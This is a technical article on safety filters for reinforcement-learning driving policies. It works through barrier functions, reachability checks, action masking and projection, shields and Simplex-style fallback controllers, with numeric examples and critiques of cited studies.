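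Later work used a BMW 7 Series test car. Pek and Althoff fed the filter random steering and acceleration commands, among other inputs, to create dangerous situations. In the 2020 study, Pek and colleagues used a planner that did not account for other traffic, and the vehicle still executed only safe trajectories. These are good tests of the filter because the planner does nothing to keep the car safe. But the 2020 scenarios came from recorded traffic, so they are weaker evidence of how other drivers would react to a car that often brakes.

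The design of the emergency trajectory also affects how cautiously the car drives. Braking from 14 m/s to a stop takes 7 seconds at 2 m/s² and 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s², and the software has to predict the movements of other road users for that whole time. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, because a gentler emergency stop would make the car hold back more often in normal driving.

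Reachability analysis can also cover road users that the sensors can't see. Where a parked van hides a side street, for example, Koschi and Althoff insert a phantom vehicle at the edge of the visible area and predict where it could go. Unlike the imaginary neighbours in the study by Yan and colleagues, the phantom vehicle represents a possible danger, so the car has to approach slowly enough to stop for it, even though there is usually no vehicle there.

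A filter can use worst-case predictions for only some of its checks. *SanDRA* uses set-based predictions to check for collisions, but uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to check compliance with traffic rules. A wrong prediction of the most likely trajectory could therefore cause the car to break a traffic rule, but it would not affect the collision check.

### Control barrier functions

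A control barrier function describes safety with a single number, h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how fast h may fall. It applies to systems in which the state changes at a rate of f(s) + g(s)·a, where f is the change that happens anyway and g determines the effect of the action a. The condition is:

∇h·(f + g·a) ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. So h can drop quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all once it is reached.

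For car following, a designer might choose h = gap − 1.8v, where v is the car's own speed, to keep the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. Suppose the gap is 50 m, the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the vehicle in front at 20 m/s. Then h = 50 − 45 = 5. The gap is shrinking by 5 m every second, and each 1 m/s² of braking adds 1.8 to the rate of change of h. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition on the car's acceleration a is −5 − 1.8a ≥ −2.5, which gives a ≤ −1.39, so the car must brake at about 1.4 m/s² or harder. Braking at 2 m/s² therefore meets the condition, but holding speed does not.

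The survey by Krasowski and colleagues omits the minus sign from the condition, apparently by mistake. Without it, h would have to rise whenever the car was in the interior of the safe set, and the car in this example would have to brake at 4.2 m/s².

The function α determines when the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 0.1h, the car would have to brake now at 2.5 m/s². With α(h) = 2h, it would not have to brake yet, but at the same speeds it would need 2.8 m/s² by the time h reached zero. A larger α therefore leaves the policy more freedom but makes the corrections later and sharper.

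The difficulty is finding a valid h. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) requires that in every state where h is zero or more, some action within the vehicle's physical limits satisfies the condition. The h in the example fails this requirement. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 45 m behind a stationary queue, and its brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s². Then h is zero, so the state counts as safe, but the condition requires braking at 13.9 m/s². Even with full braking, the car needs 52 m to stop and hits the queue.

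A valid function must account for braking. For a stationary obstacle, h = gap − v²/12 subtracts the distance the car needs to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the car always has an allowed action. Moving traffic, steering and changing grip make a valid function much harder to find. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable h is not easy to find when obstacles move, and Kim and colleagues say the search is generally difficult for nonlinear systems.

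Kim and colleagues' filter simulates a library of emergency manoeuvres from the current state, which avoids constructing such a function in advance. It records the lowest value of the safety measure during each manoeuvre. From the manoeuvres that stay safe, it chooses the one that leaves the widest range of permitted actions, then changes the proposed action as little as needed to fit that range. The simulations include motorway driving with sudden changes in grip, but the physical tests used only a small ground robot and a drone.

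However, the guarantee is weaker because the simulation covers only a limited time. A manoeuvre may stay safe for three seconds but leave the vehicle with no safe action in the fourth. To rule this out, each manoeuvre must end in a state that is safe indefinitely. The induction again depends on this condition. If no manoeuvre passes, the filter switches to a contingency action that the guarantee does not cover.

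### When the measured gap is wrong

All three methods use estimated positions and speeds. Underestimating the distance to an object makes the car more cautious, while overestimating it can make the filter approve an unsafe action.

If the sensors overestimate the gap by 5 m in the RSS example, with both cars at 25 m/s, the car starts its proper response at a true gap of 73 m instead of 78 m. In the worst case, it is still travelling at 6.3 m/s when it reaches the car in front, which has already stopped. In the barrier example, if the sensors measure a gap of 50 m when the true gap is 47 m, the filter requires braking at only 1.4 m/s² when the car should brake at 2.2 m/s².

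Speed errors can do more harm. Buerkle and colleagues say that a 3 m/s error typically leads to safety violations. If the filter in the barrier example measured the speed of the vehicle in front as 23 m/s instead of 20, it would not require any braking. In the RSS example, if the car in front is really travelling at 22 m/s instead of 25, the required gap is 87 m instead of 78 m.

If engineers know the largest possible measurement error, they can allow for it. With RSS or a barrier function, they can subtract the maximum distance error from the measured gap and use the lowest plausible speed for the vehicle in front. Set-based reachability already includes the error, because it predicts movement from a range of initial positions and speeds. With errors of up to 1 m and 1 m/s, the region where another car might be is 4 m longer at each end after three seconds. These allowances apply even when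 the sensors are accurate.

The effects of errors in sideways position are less gradual. According to Buerkle and colleagues, an error of about 1 m can make a vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. If the software mistakenly locates the car ahead in the next lane, it no longer applies the following-distance rule to that car, and the filter may approve accelerating into it.

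Buerkle and colleagues propose a simple monitor that compares each reported object with the lidar measurements and checks whether its movement is physically plausible. The position check reliably catches only errors that make an object seem too far away, which are the dangerous ones. This check still depends on the lidar, which the main perception system may use too.

Allowances for measurement error do not cover an object that the sensors miss completely. Phantom vehicles represent hidden traffic only outside the field of view, which Koschi and Althoff define as the area where the car is guaranteed to detect every other road user. Phantom vehicles therefore offer no protection when the sensors miss a motorcycle inside that area, like the one described in the first section.

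## Masking, replacing and projecting actions

A safety filter needs a rule for what to do when the policy would choose an action outside the set verified as safe. Krasowski and colleagues divide the options into masking, replacement and projection. All three execute only verified-safe actions, so they give the same guarantee, but they differ in how the car moves after a correction and in what the policy learns from it.

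### One proposal, four outcomes

Suppose a car on a motorway can accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s² in either direction, with positive values to the left. Because of the traffic alongside, the filter can verify only values from −1 to 1 as safe. The table shows what the car does if the policy proposes 3 and if it proposes 0.8, which is safe.

| Method | What the filter does | Proposal of 3 | Proposal of 0.8 |
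|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Executes the nearest verified-safe action | 1 | 0.8 |
| Continuous masking | Shrinks the policy's whole range to fit the verified set | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Random replacement | Swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one | Any value from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Failsafe replacement | Swaps an unsafe action for a fixed safe one | 0 | 0.8 |

### Masking

Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With a short list of manoeuvres, the filter tests every one and sets the probability of those that fail to zero. It then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

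π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s)

The sum runs over the verified-safe actions a′. Suppose the policy in the lane change example gives "change left" a probability of 0.6, "hold speed" 0.2, "slow down" 0.1, and the other two manoeuvres 0.05 each. If the filter verifies only "hold speed" and "slow down" as safe, their probabilities become 0.2 / 0.3 and 0.1 / 0.3, so the car holds its speed two times out of three.

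Algorithms that learn Q estimate a state's value from the best action available in it, so with a mask they must also limit this search to verified-safe actions. Otherwise, the estimated value of the car's position behind the truck would be based on a lane change that the filter will never allow.

With continuous actions there are infinitely many values to test. Krasowski and colleagues propose a simple alternative, which maps the policy's full range linearly onto the verified one:

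ã = (a − a_min) · (b_max − b_min) / (a_max − a_min) + b_min

Here a_min and a_max are the limits of the full range, and b_min and b_max are the limits of the verified range. In the example, ã = (3 + 4) × 2/8 − 1 = 0.75.

One drawback is that the same output now has different effects. A proposal of 3 produces 0.75 beside traffic and 3 on an empty road, and the policy has to learn the difference. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, describe the same problem for numbered steering actions. If action 0 means −0.2 in one state and 0.3 in another, the policy can't learn a consistent link between the action and its effect. They therefore kept the numbering fixed and blocked the unavailable actions.

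The formula also requires the verified set to be a box with the same centre as the full range. If a car on the left reduces the verified range to between −1 and 0.2, the largest interval centred on zero is −0.2 to 0.2, and the policy loses most of its room to move right. Combining steering and braking is harder still because both use the tyres' grip, so the safe combinations don't form a box. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) notes that most masking work uses discrete actions and that earlier continuous masks were limited to intervals.

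### Replacement and shields

Replacement lets the policy choose freely and steps in only if the choice fails the check:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise ψ(s)

The function ψ provides the substitute action by either drawing at random from the verified set or calling a failsafe controller. Random drawing requires the verified set, while a failsafe controller needs only one safe action. For this reason, Krasowski and colleagues say a failsafe controller can be the only feasible option when time is short. In Pek and Althoff's filter, the stored emergency trajectory serves as the failsafe.

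Some filters replace a rejected action with one closer to the original proposal. According to Krasowski and colleagues' survey, Shao and colleagues (2021) tried random actions near the rejected one and executed the closest that passed, or a failsafe action if none passed. They tested this in simulated motorway driving, among other tasks.

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the shield, an early and influential form of replacement, in 2018. It starts from rules in temporal logic, such as "never enter the junction on red". Software converts the rules into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks whether the system is following them, and then checks which actions could lead to a violation. The policy outputs a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none on the list is safe, it picks a safe action at random. SanDRA goes down a language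 model's ranking in a similar way.

The advantage of a shield is that it can enforce rules about sequences of events as well as distances. But Krasowski and colleagues point out that the effort of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. The 10²⁵ combinations counted in the first section would be far too many, so such a shield needs a much coarser description of traffic.

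### Projection

Projection executes the verified-safe action closest to the proposal:

ã = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

Projection works well with control barrier functions because their condition is linear in the action. If the designer measures the straight-line distance between actions, finding the closest allowed action is a quadratic program, which computers solve efficiently. In the earlier barrier example, where the car had to brake at 1.4 m/s² or harder, projection changes a proposal to hold speed into braking at exactly 1.4 m/s².

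The "closest" safe action may have no clear meaning when the actions are a list of manoeuvres. For example, slowing down and holding speed are both safe alternatives to changing to the left lane, but neither is obviously closer to a lane change.

Krasowski and colleagues found that executing an action on the edge of the verified set often leaves a small verified set at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the set to almost nothing. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the edge. Rounding errors can also make an action on the edge unsafe or leave the calculation without a solution.

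### Effects on exploration

The filter also changes which actions a policy tries during training. Suppose the policy's proposals follow a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Practically all of them are unsafe. Projection turns these into 1 and failsafe replacement turns them into 0, so the policy never gets to try 0.5, which might have been better. Continuous masking keeps the bell shape but moves the centre to 0.75 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.125. Random replacement spreads the executed actions evenly from −1 to 1.

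The balance is different early in training, when the policy might propose any value between −4 and 4 with equal probability. Projection then executes 1 and −1 on 37.5% of steps each, so only a quarter of the experience comes from strictly inside the verified set. Random replacement covers the set evenly, which helps in a simulator. In a real car, a new random value ten times a second would feel like swerving, even though each value was safe.

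### What to record for learning

After a correction, the training data could contain the action the policy proposed or the one the car executed. Suppose the policy proposes 3 m/s², projection changes this to 1 m/s², and the step earns a reward of 0.8. The designer may also subtract a penalty for the correction, here 0.1 per m/s². Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
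|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 3 | 0.8 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 3 | 0.6 |
| Executed action | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both | 3 and 1, as separate entries | 0.6 and 0.8 |

Whether it is better to store the proposed action or the executed one depends partly on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy, so *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) says they must store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions from any source, so they can also store the executed action and treat the filter as an expert to imitate.

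When the proposed action is stored without a penalty, proposals of 2, 3 and 4 all lead to the same executed action and the same reward, so nothing in the data favours the one closest to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The paper compares training that treats the filter as part of the environment with training that builds it into the policy and differentiates through it. Aliasing did more harm when the filter was built into the policy. This may be because, as in the example, changing the proposal from 3 to 3.1 leaves the executed action at 1, so the derivative is zero and the training signal disappears.

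A penalty restores a reason to prefer 2 over 4. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) similarly adds a training term that pulls proposed actions towards the filtered ones. This reduces interventions and keeps proposals close to the safe set, where the study's linear approximation of safety is more accurate.

### A benchmark without cars

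Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor drone that moves only in a vertical plane. They combined each method with five learning setups: SAC, TD3 (another off-policy algorithm), DQN (which learns Q for discrete actions), and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They trained every combination ten times from different random starting points. All the filters used the same precomputed safe set.

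None of the filtered policies violated the safety limits. In the final quadrotor tests, unfiltered policies trained with the three continuous setups had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96. Unfiltered PPO with discrete actions had no violations, so in that case the filter mattered only during training.

Random replacement earned the highest reward on average across the five setups, but the order varied. With TD3, masking had the best mean reward in the quadrotor tests, at −0.16, followed by random replacement at −0.19, projection at −0.25 and failsafe replacement at −0.26. With continuous PPO, failsafe replacement came first at −0.27 and masking last at −0.43. Projection also intervened often, changing 52% of actions with SAC, compared with 5% for random replacement.

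The record used for learning sometimes affected the results more than the choice of method did. The next table shows the quadrotor results for random replacement, where a reward closer to zero is better.

| Record | Discrete PPO: reward | Discrete PPO: actions changed | TD3: reward | TD3: actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.13 | 2% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.11 | 0% | −0.21 | 13% |
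| Executed action | −0.42 | 82% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Both | −0.38 | 32% | −0.21 | 6% |

Storing the executed action badly damaged training with PPO, as theory predicts for an on-policy algorithm, but made little difference with TD3. The penalty hardly changed either row here, but it helped where the filter had been intervening often. For discrete PPO with failsafe replacement, the penalty cut the share of changed actions from 41% to 1% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible and advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a similar formulation.

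They also argue that the results probably transfer to real systems, since engineers often verify a simplified model with an allowance for error. Extending the results to driving is a large step. The pendulum's state has two variables and the quadrotor's has six, nothing else moves, and the safe set stays the same, whereas on a road other vehicles change the safe set several times a second. The researchers themselves call for comparisons on more complex tasks.

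### Results from driving

Driving studies rarely compare the methods directly. Wang (2022), as summarised by Krasowski and colleagues, found that a masked policy reached its goal less often than one with projection, but the masked policy could choose from only three actions, which may explain the difference. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that policies learned slightly faster with masking than with projection on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set distance from the vehicle in front.

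Discrete masking has worked well for lane changes. Delavari and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff in which a filter used set-based prediction to mask lane changes that might end in a collision. On recorded German motorway traffic, the filtered policy had no collisions and learned considerably faster than one that explored without a filter. However, as in Pek and colleagues' tests, the recorded vehicles could not react to the car.

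*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) claims that its mask guarantees safe decisions, but that guarantee depends on the check used to mask actions. To save time, the check predicts other vehicles' motion by assuming a constant speed or their single most likely action. This leaves the same gap as the constant-speed rule in the first section.

He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a mask from RSS distances for five manoeuvres. The mask blocks speeding up if the vehicle in front is too close, slowing down if the vehicle behind is too close, and changing into a lane if a vehicle there is too close. They tested the method in simulation and on a real vehicle, and report that it drastically reduced collisions.

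The published algorithm never blocks holding speed. The policy therefore always has an action available, but that action may be unsafe, which is a serious weakness. In the lane change example, the car could keep driving at 25 m/s towards the truck, however small the gap became. If another car was also close behind and the neighbouring lanes were blocked, the mask would leave only holding speed, although RSS itself would require braking.

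Projection has worked on small real vehicles. Krasowski and colleagues report that Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) applied it to simulated motorway driving and to a physical F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale racing model. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) tested projection in dense simulated traffic at a roundabout and an intersection. At each step, their filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. It then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the predicted clearances within safe limits.

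The filter also models cars as rectangles, which leaves more room to manoeuvre than the circles common in robotics. A circle that covers a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is 4.8 m across, wider than most traffic lanes.

Xu and colleagues report no collisions with the filter. In recorded roundabout traffic covering 1,264 human drivers and 115 km, the median journey with the filter took 14% less time than the human drivers' median. That distance is too short to estimate crash rates well, because even with no crashes the 95% upper limit is about one every 38 km. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that all vehicles cooperate and share their positions and routes without delay. Traffic that includes human drivers doesn't meet these assumptions.

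Safety limits can also be built into the policy. *A Safe and Efficient Self-evolving Algorithm for Decision-making and Control* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to output a general preference, such as a tendency to move left, and an optimiser to turn that preference into steering and acceleration under hard constraints. The paper reports collision-free training that took the equivalent of less than ten minutes of real driving. But its traffic model, too, assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed.

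Some recent masks make learning easier without verifying safety. Delavari and colleagues masked steering values more than 0.2 from the current one, where full lock is 1, to rule out unrealistic jumps. In CARLA, this policy needed 2.8 million training steps to reach a target reward, compared with 1.9 million for a policy that could use all 22 combinations of steering and throttle. A version that chose changes in steering instead of absolute values needed only 1.0 million.

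Test results were mixed. On routes with one turn, the masked policy succeeded in 25% of drives, the full version in 75% and the version with relative steering in 70%. On straight routes, the masked policy and the version with relative steering succeeded in 100% of drives, and the full version in 50%. There were only four routes of each type. Each policy drove every route five times and always took its most likely action, so repeated drives may have been almost identical, and one route could change a success rate by 25 percentage points. The paper gives no collision rates. A mask against abrupt steering could also block an emergency swerve.

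### How a policy comes to depend on its filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never experience the consequences of its unsafe proposals. In the sideways acceleration example, it can propose 3 m/s² throughout training and receive the reward for 1 m/s². If someone then removes the filter, the car accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² next to traffic. This policy may be more dangerous than one trained without a filter, which crashed in simulation and learned from it.

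Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a policy relies on its safety filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* acknowledges that policies may perform badly without their filter, but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, considers it essential to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that using the same filter throughout need not reduce long-run performance.

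These arguments depend on the filter working. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, the filter may approve a swerve towards it, and a policy that has learned to rely on the filter for safety offers little protection. Because of this reliance, a low crash rate with the filter on is weak evidence that the policy is safe on its own. Developers would need to test that in simulation with the filter off.

A policy's dependence on its filter also makes the filter harder to change. Suppose better sensors let engineers widen the verified range from ±1 to ±2. With projection, a proposal of 3 now produces 2 instead of 1, and with continuous masking it produces 1.5 instead of 0.75. Both new outputs are still safe, but the policy may overshoot its lane because it learned to drive with gentler responses. Developers may therefore have to retrain the planner when they change the safety layer, even if a certified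 layer lets them change the planner freely, as Pek, Koschi and Althoff hoped.

A filter can also shift risk to hazards it doesn't cover. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter that kept a vehicle away from obstacles on a track. With the filter on, the vehicle hit almost none of them and nearly always completed the track. But policies trained with the filter hit the curb more often than policies trained without it, in both training and testing.

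Penalizing interventions is one remedy, since it teaches the policy to propose safe actions itself. Another is to withdraw the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that when a shield was suddenly switched off, policies had been relying on it too heavily. It proposes applying the shield with a probability p that falls over time, so that the policy starts receiving the negative rewards for unsafe actions. At p = 0.9, about one unsafe proposal in ten goes through. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a public road it would mean deliberately letting the car take unsafe actions.

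### When no safe action remains

If no action passes the check, the masking formula divides by zero, projection has no solution, and random replacement has no actions to choose from. A correct filter should always leave at least one action if the vehicle starts in a safe state and the filter's assumptions hold. Those assumptions can fail when another driver breaks a rule assumed in the model, or when a vehicle appears where the sensors had reported an empty road.

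A filter can also run out of actions because it is badly designed, like the earlier barrier function that required harder braking than the car could manage. Xu and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of filters that check only one step ahead, especially when vehicles merge or enter a roundabout. They criticise an existing filter for connected vehicles because it responds with an emergency stop that is not guaranteed to be safe. Their own filter checks the whole stop in advance, so under the model's assumptions the car can always brake along its planned route.

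Other designs keep a separate controller in reserve. In the 2020 lane-change study, the system switched to adaptive cruise control, and *Turning Safety into Competence* uses a learned fallback policy. Krasowski and colleagues suggest reusing the last valid solution or calling a failsafe controller. The last valid solution must be a complete manoeuvre to a safe state, like Pek and Althoff's stored emergency trajectory.

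## Switching to a fallback controller

The failsafe described in the previous section replaces a single action. A monitor can also switch the whole driving task from the learned policy to a simpler controller until the danger has passed. Engineers call such designs runtime assurance because the safety argument relies on checks during the drive and doesn't require a proof that the policy is correct.

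### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade the control software of a running system without trusting the new version. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, describes the design's three parts. They are a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a baseline controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that selects which of the two drives, many times a second.

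1. The high-performance controller, here the learned policy, proposes a command.
2. The decision module estimates whether the baseline controller could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over now.
3. If it could, with some margin to spare, the policy's command goes to the wheels and brakes.
4. If the margin is used up, the baseline controller takes command and keeps it until the conditions for switching back are met.

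Zheng and colleagues write the switching condition as a formula:

executed action = π(s) if V(s) ≥ δ, otherwise π_safe(s)

V(s) measures how far the vehicle is from states where the baseline controller π_safe could no longer keep it safe, and δ is a buffer. V can come from a barrier function or a reachable set.

### How early the switch must come

Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 25 m/s and its baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 m to stop, so V is the gap minus 62.5 m. Switching at V = 0 would be too late. If 0.3 seconds pass between the measurement and the first braking, and the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the car covers 7.6 m, reaches 25.6 m/s and then needs 65.5 m to stop. The switch must therefore happen at a gap of at least 73.1 m, so δ must be at least 10.6 m at this speed.

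| Gap at the switch | Result |
|---|---|
| 75 m | The car stops 1.9 m before the queue |
| 70 m | The car hits the queue at 5.6 m/s |
| 50 m | The car hits the queue at 15.2 m/s (55 km/h) |

A module that switches when the car is two seconds from a collision at its current speed can fail this test. At 25 m/s, as in this example, it switches at 50 m, which is too late. At 12.5 m/s it switches at 25 m and the car needs only 21 m, so tests at town speeds would not reveal the problem.

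With Simplex, the last moment for switching often comes before the car reaches an inevitable collision state, because it depends on this baseline controller and not on the best possible driver. A baseline that braked at 8 m/s² could wait until the gap was 49 m. Both that figure and the 73 m assume a dry road. If the tyres allow braking at only 3 m/s², the car that switched at 75 m hits the queue at 15.8 m/s.

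### Switching back

If the policy regained control as soon as V rose above δ, it might make the same mistake again, and the two controllers would alternate. Zheng and colleagues report that a system may similarly flip between modes when a sensor fault develops gradually, such as a drifting calibration. A common remedy is to set a higher threshold for returning to the policy than for leaving it, say 20 m for returning and 10.6 m for leaving. The module can also keep checking the policy's proposals in the background and return control only after they have been acceptable for several seconds.

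In some designs, a person decides when to leave the fallback controller. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, built a monitor for a parcel delivery vehicle and tested it on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track. The monitor uses lidar to look for obstacles in a zone around the vehicle that depends on its speed and steering angle, and checks whether the camera image is sharp. If it detects an obstacle in the zone or a blurred image, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. Only a safety driver, in the vehicle or at a remote control centre, can release the brake by choosing another driving mode. This prevents the vehicle from switching back and forth between controllers, but it stays where it stopped until the safety driver responds.

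### Checkers that don't drive

In the doer/checker pattern, the doer drives the car and the checker only checks its commands. The doer can be large and unverified as long as the checker is simple and reliable. Simplex is similar, except that its baseline controller can also drive. A pure checker can only block a command, and another component must then stop the car.

Certified Control, a design by Jackson and colleagues that Aniculaesei and colleagues summarise, simplifies the checker's work further. The doer must submit a certificate with each action, containing evidence that the action is safe, such as lidar data showing a clear road. The checker only examines the evidence, which is much less work than finding it. The weak point is probably the source of the evidence. If the doer's own perception produced it, a truck the doer overlooked will be missing from the certificate too.

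Carmakers and robotaxi companies use parts of both patterns. Waymo's onboard layer that verifies trajectories, described in the first section, is a checker. The company's safety report also describes a second computer that runs in the background and brings the car to a stop if the main one fails. Zheng and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz duplicated the brakes and steering in DRIVE PILOT, its level 3 system. They warn that the logic for handing over between duplicated systems can itself fail, and that research papers rarely examine it. In the Pony.ai crash described in the first section, the shutdown worked but the handover failed.

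### Letting the verified layer use learned outputs

A simple baseline tends to brake too often. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of the 2026 design, runs a classical lidar algorithm alongside the learned perception system. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, it must detect anything half a metre tall within 30 m. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay can stop in that distance from about 57 km/h. Above that speed, it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle within this range, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. But this layer doesn't use lane information, so it can also stop for a car parked in the next lane.

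Synergistic Simplex adds two links between the layers. The safety layer sends the planner the constraint that its action violated, and the planner can propose one alternative before the safety layer brakes. The safety layer also receives the learned system's lane markings, so it brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle without braking for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest.

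The second link breaks a rule in certification standards, which Bansal and colleagues say prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs. They try to show when an exception is harmless. They draw the software as a graph of functions that can pass faults to one another, and allow the safety layer to use a learned function only if no path connects it to the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition in their system, but a function that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could make both layers miss an obstacle.

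The proof covers the case where obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. If both fail, the risk depends on the probability that the lane fault alone causes a failure (f₁), the probability that the missed obstacle causes one (f₂), and the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer (f₃).

| Design | Probability of failure if both functions are faulty | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
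|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |

With these invented values, the risk nearly triples, though Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal. Their claim that lane faults introduce no new failure modes is also hard to accept. If wrong lane markings make an obstacle straight ahead appear to be in the next lane, the older design brakes and the new one coasts into it. Two functions can also pass the graph test while sharing a camera, so dirt on that camera could disturb both.

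The experiments used a parked obstacle in CARLA, with no other traffic, in clear daylight, and ten runs per setting. When the learned driver missed an obstacle in its own lane, it crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with either version of the layer. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, the car never crashed, but it completed the route in only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex, compared with seven of ten with the new design. The driving model in CARLA couldn't accept constraints, so the researchers tested the first link separately in another simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs. All of this assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although the guarantee also covers vehicles moving away from the car. It doesn't cover crossing or oncoming traffic.

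### Adjusting caution to the policy's confidence

A switch is all or nothing. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, propose a gradual version, in which the safety layer becomes stricter as confidence in the policy falls. Their simulated racing car has three backup manoeuvres, all of which brake to a stop, with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right. The clearance h is the distance to the track boundary along the best of the three. At every step the filter applies the earlier barrier condition in the form

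h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ·h(now)

so the car may use up at most a fraction γ of its clearance. With 2 m of clearance, a γ of 0.08 lets it lose 16 cm in one step and a γ of 0.55 lets it lose 1.1 m. A separate network sets γ between these two values. It tries to reconstruct the current lidar scans after training on scans the policy has seen, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.

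Each method drove 60 laps with the tyre grip the filter assumed and 60 with much less grip, without adjustment to the filter.

| Method | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

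The adjustable filter was as safe as the strict one and slightly faster. However, the network that measures confidence can't detect grip. The filter became stricter in sharp corners because they were unfamiliar to the network, and low grip happened to matter in those same corners. On a familiar, gentle bend covered in ice, the network's confidence would stay high and the filter would stay permissive. Borquez and Fisac acknowledge this limitation and call their results preliminary. The gain in speed was also small, since the always-strict filter lost at most 1.2 seconds a lap.

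### Safe commands that ruin the trip

A car can avoid every collision and still fail at its task if it skips a required checkpoint, enters a restricted area or runs out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the driving unsafe or the trip impossible. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

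They injected faulty commands into 108 simulated drives per method. Without a monitor, 44% of the trips succeeded, the same share as with a Simplex design that checked only for physical danger. The new monitor raised success to 73% and cut the share of trips that violated a restricted area from 31% to 15%. The comparison is weak evidence against Simplex, which had no information about checkpoints or fuel and so could not have detected these faults. The new monitor's success rate rose from 52% with one step of prediction to 72% with four, and hardly changed with more.

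In all 30 failed trips that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback controller had taken over but could not prevent the failure. The car became physically unsafe in 24 of them, and 21 involved dense traffic. The fallback controller could do little except slow down, so better detection would not have been enough.

### When the fallback causes the harm

Even a routine emergency stop can hurt people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises workplace data, obtained by TechCrunch, on dozens of injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Contractors at Zoox also said its software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly.

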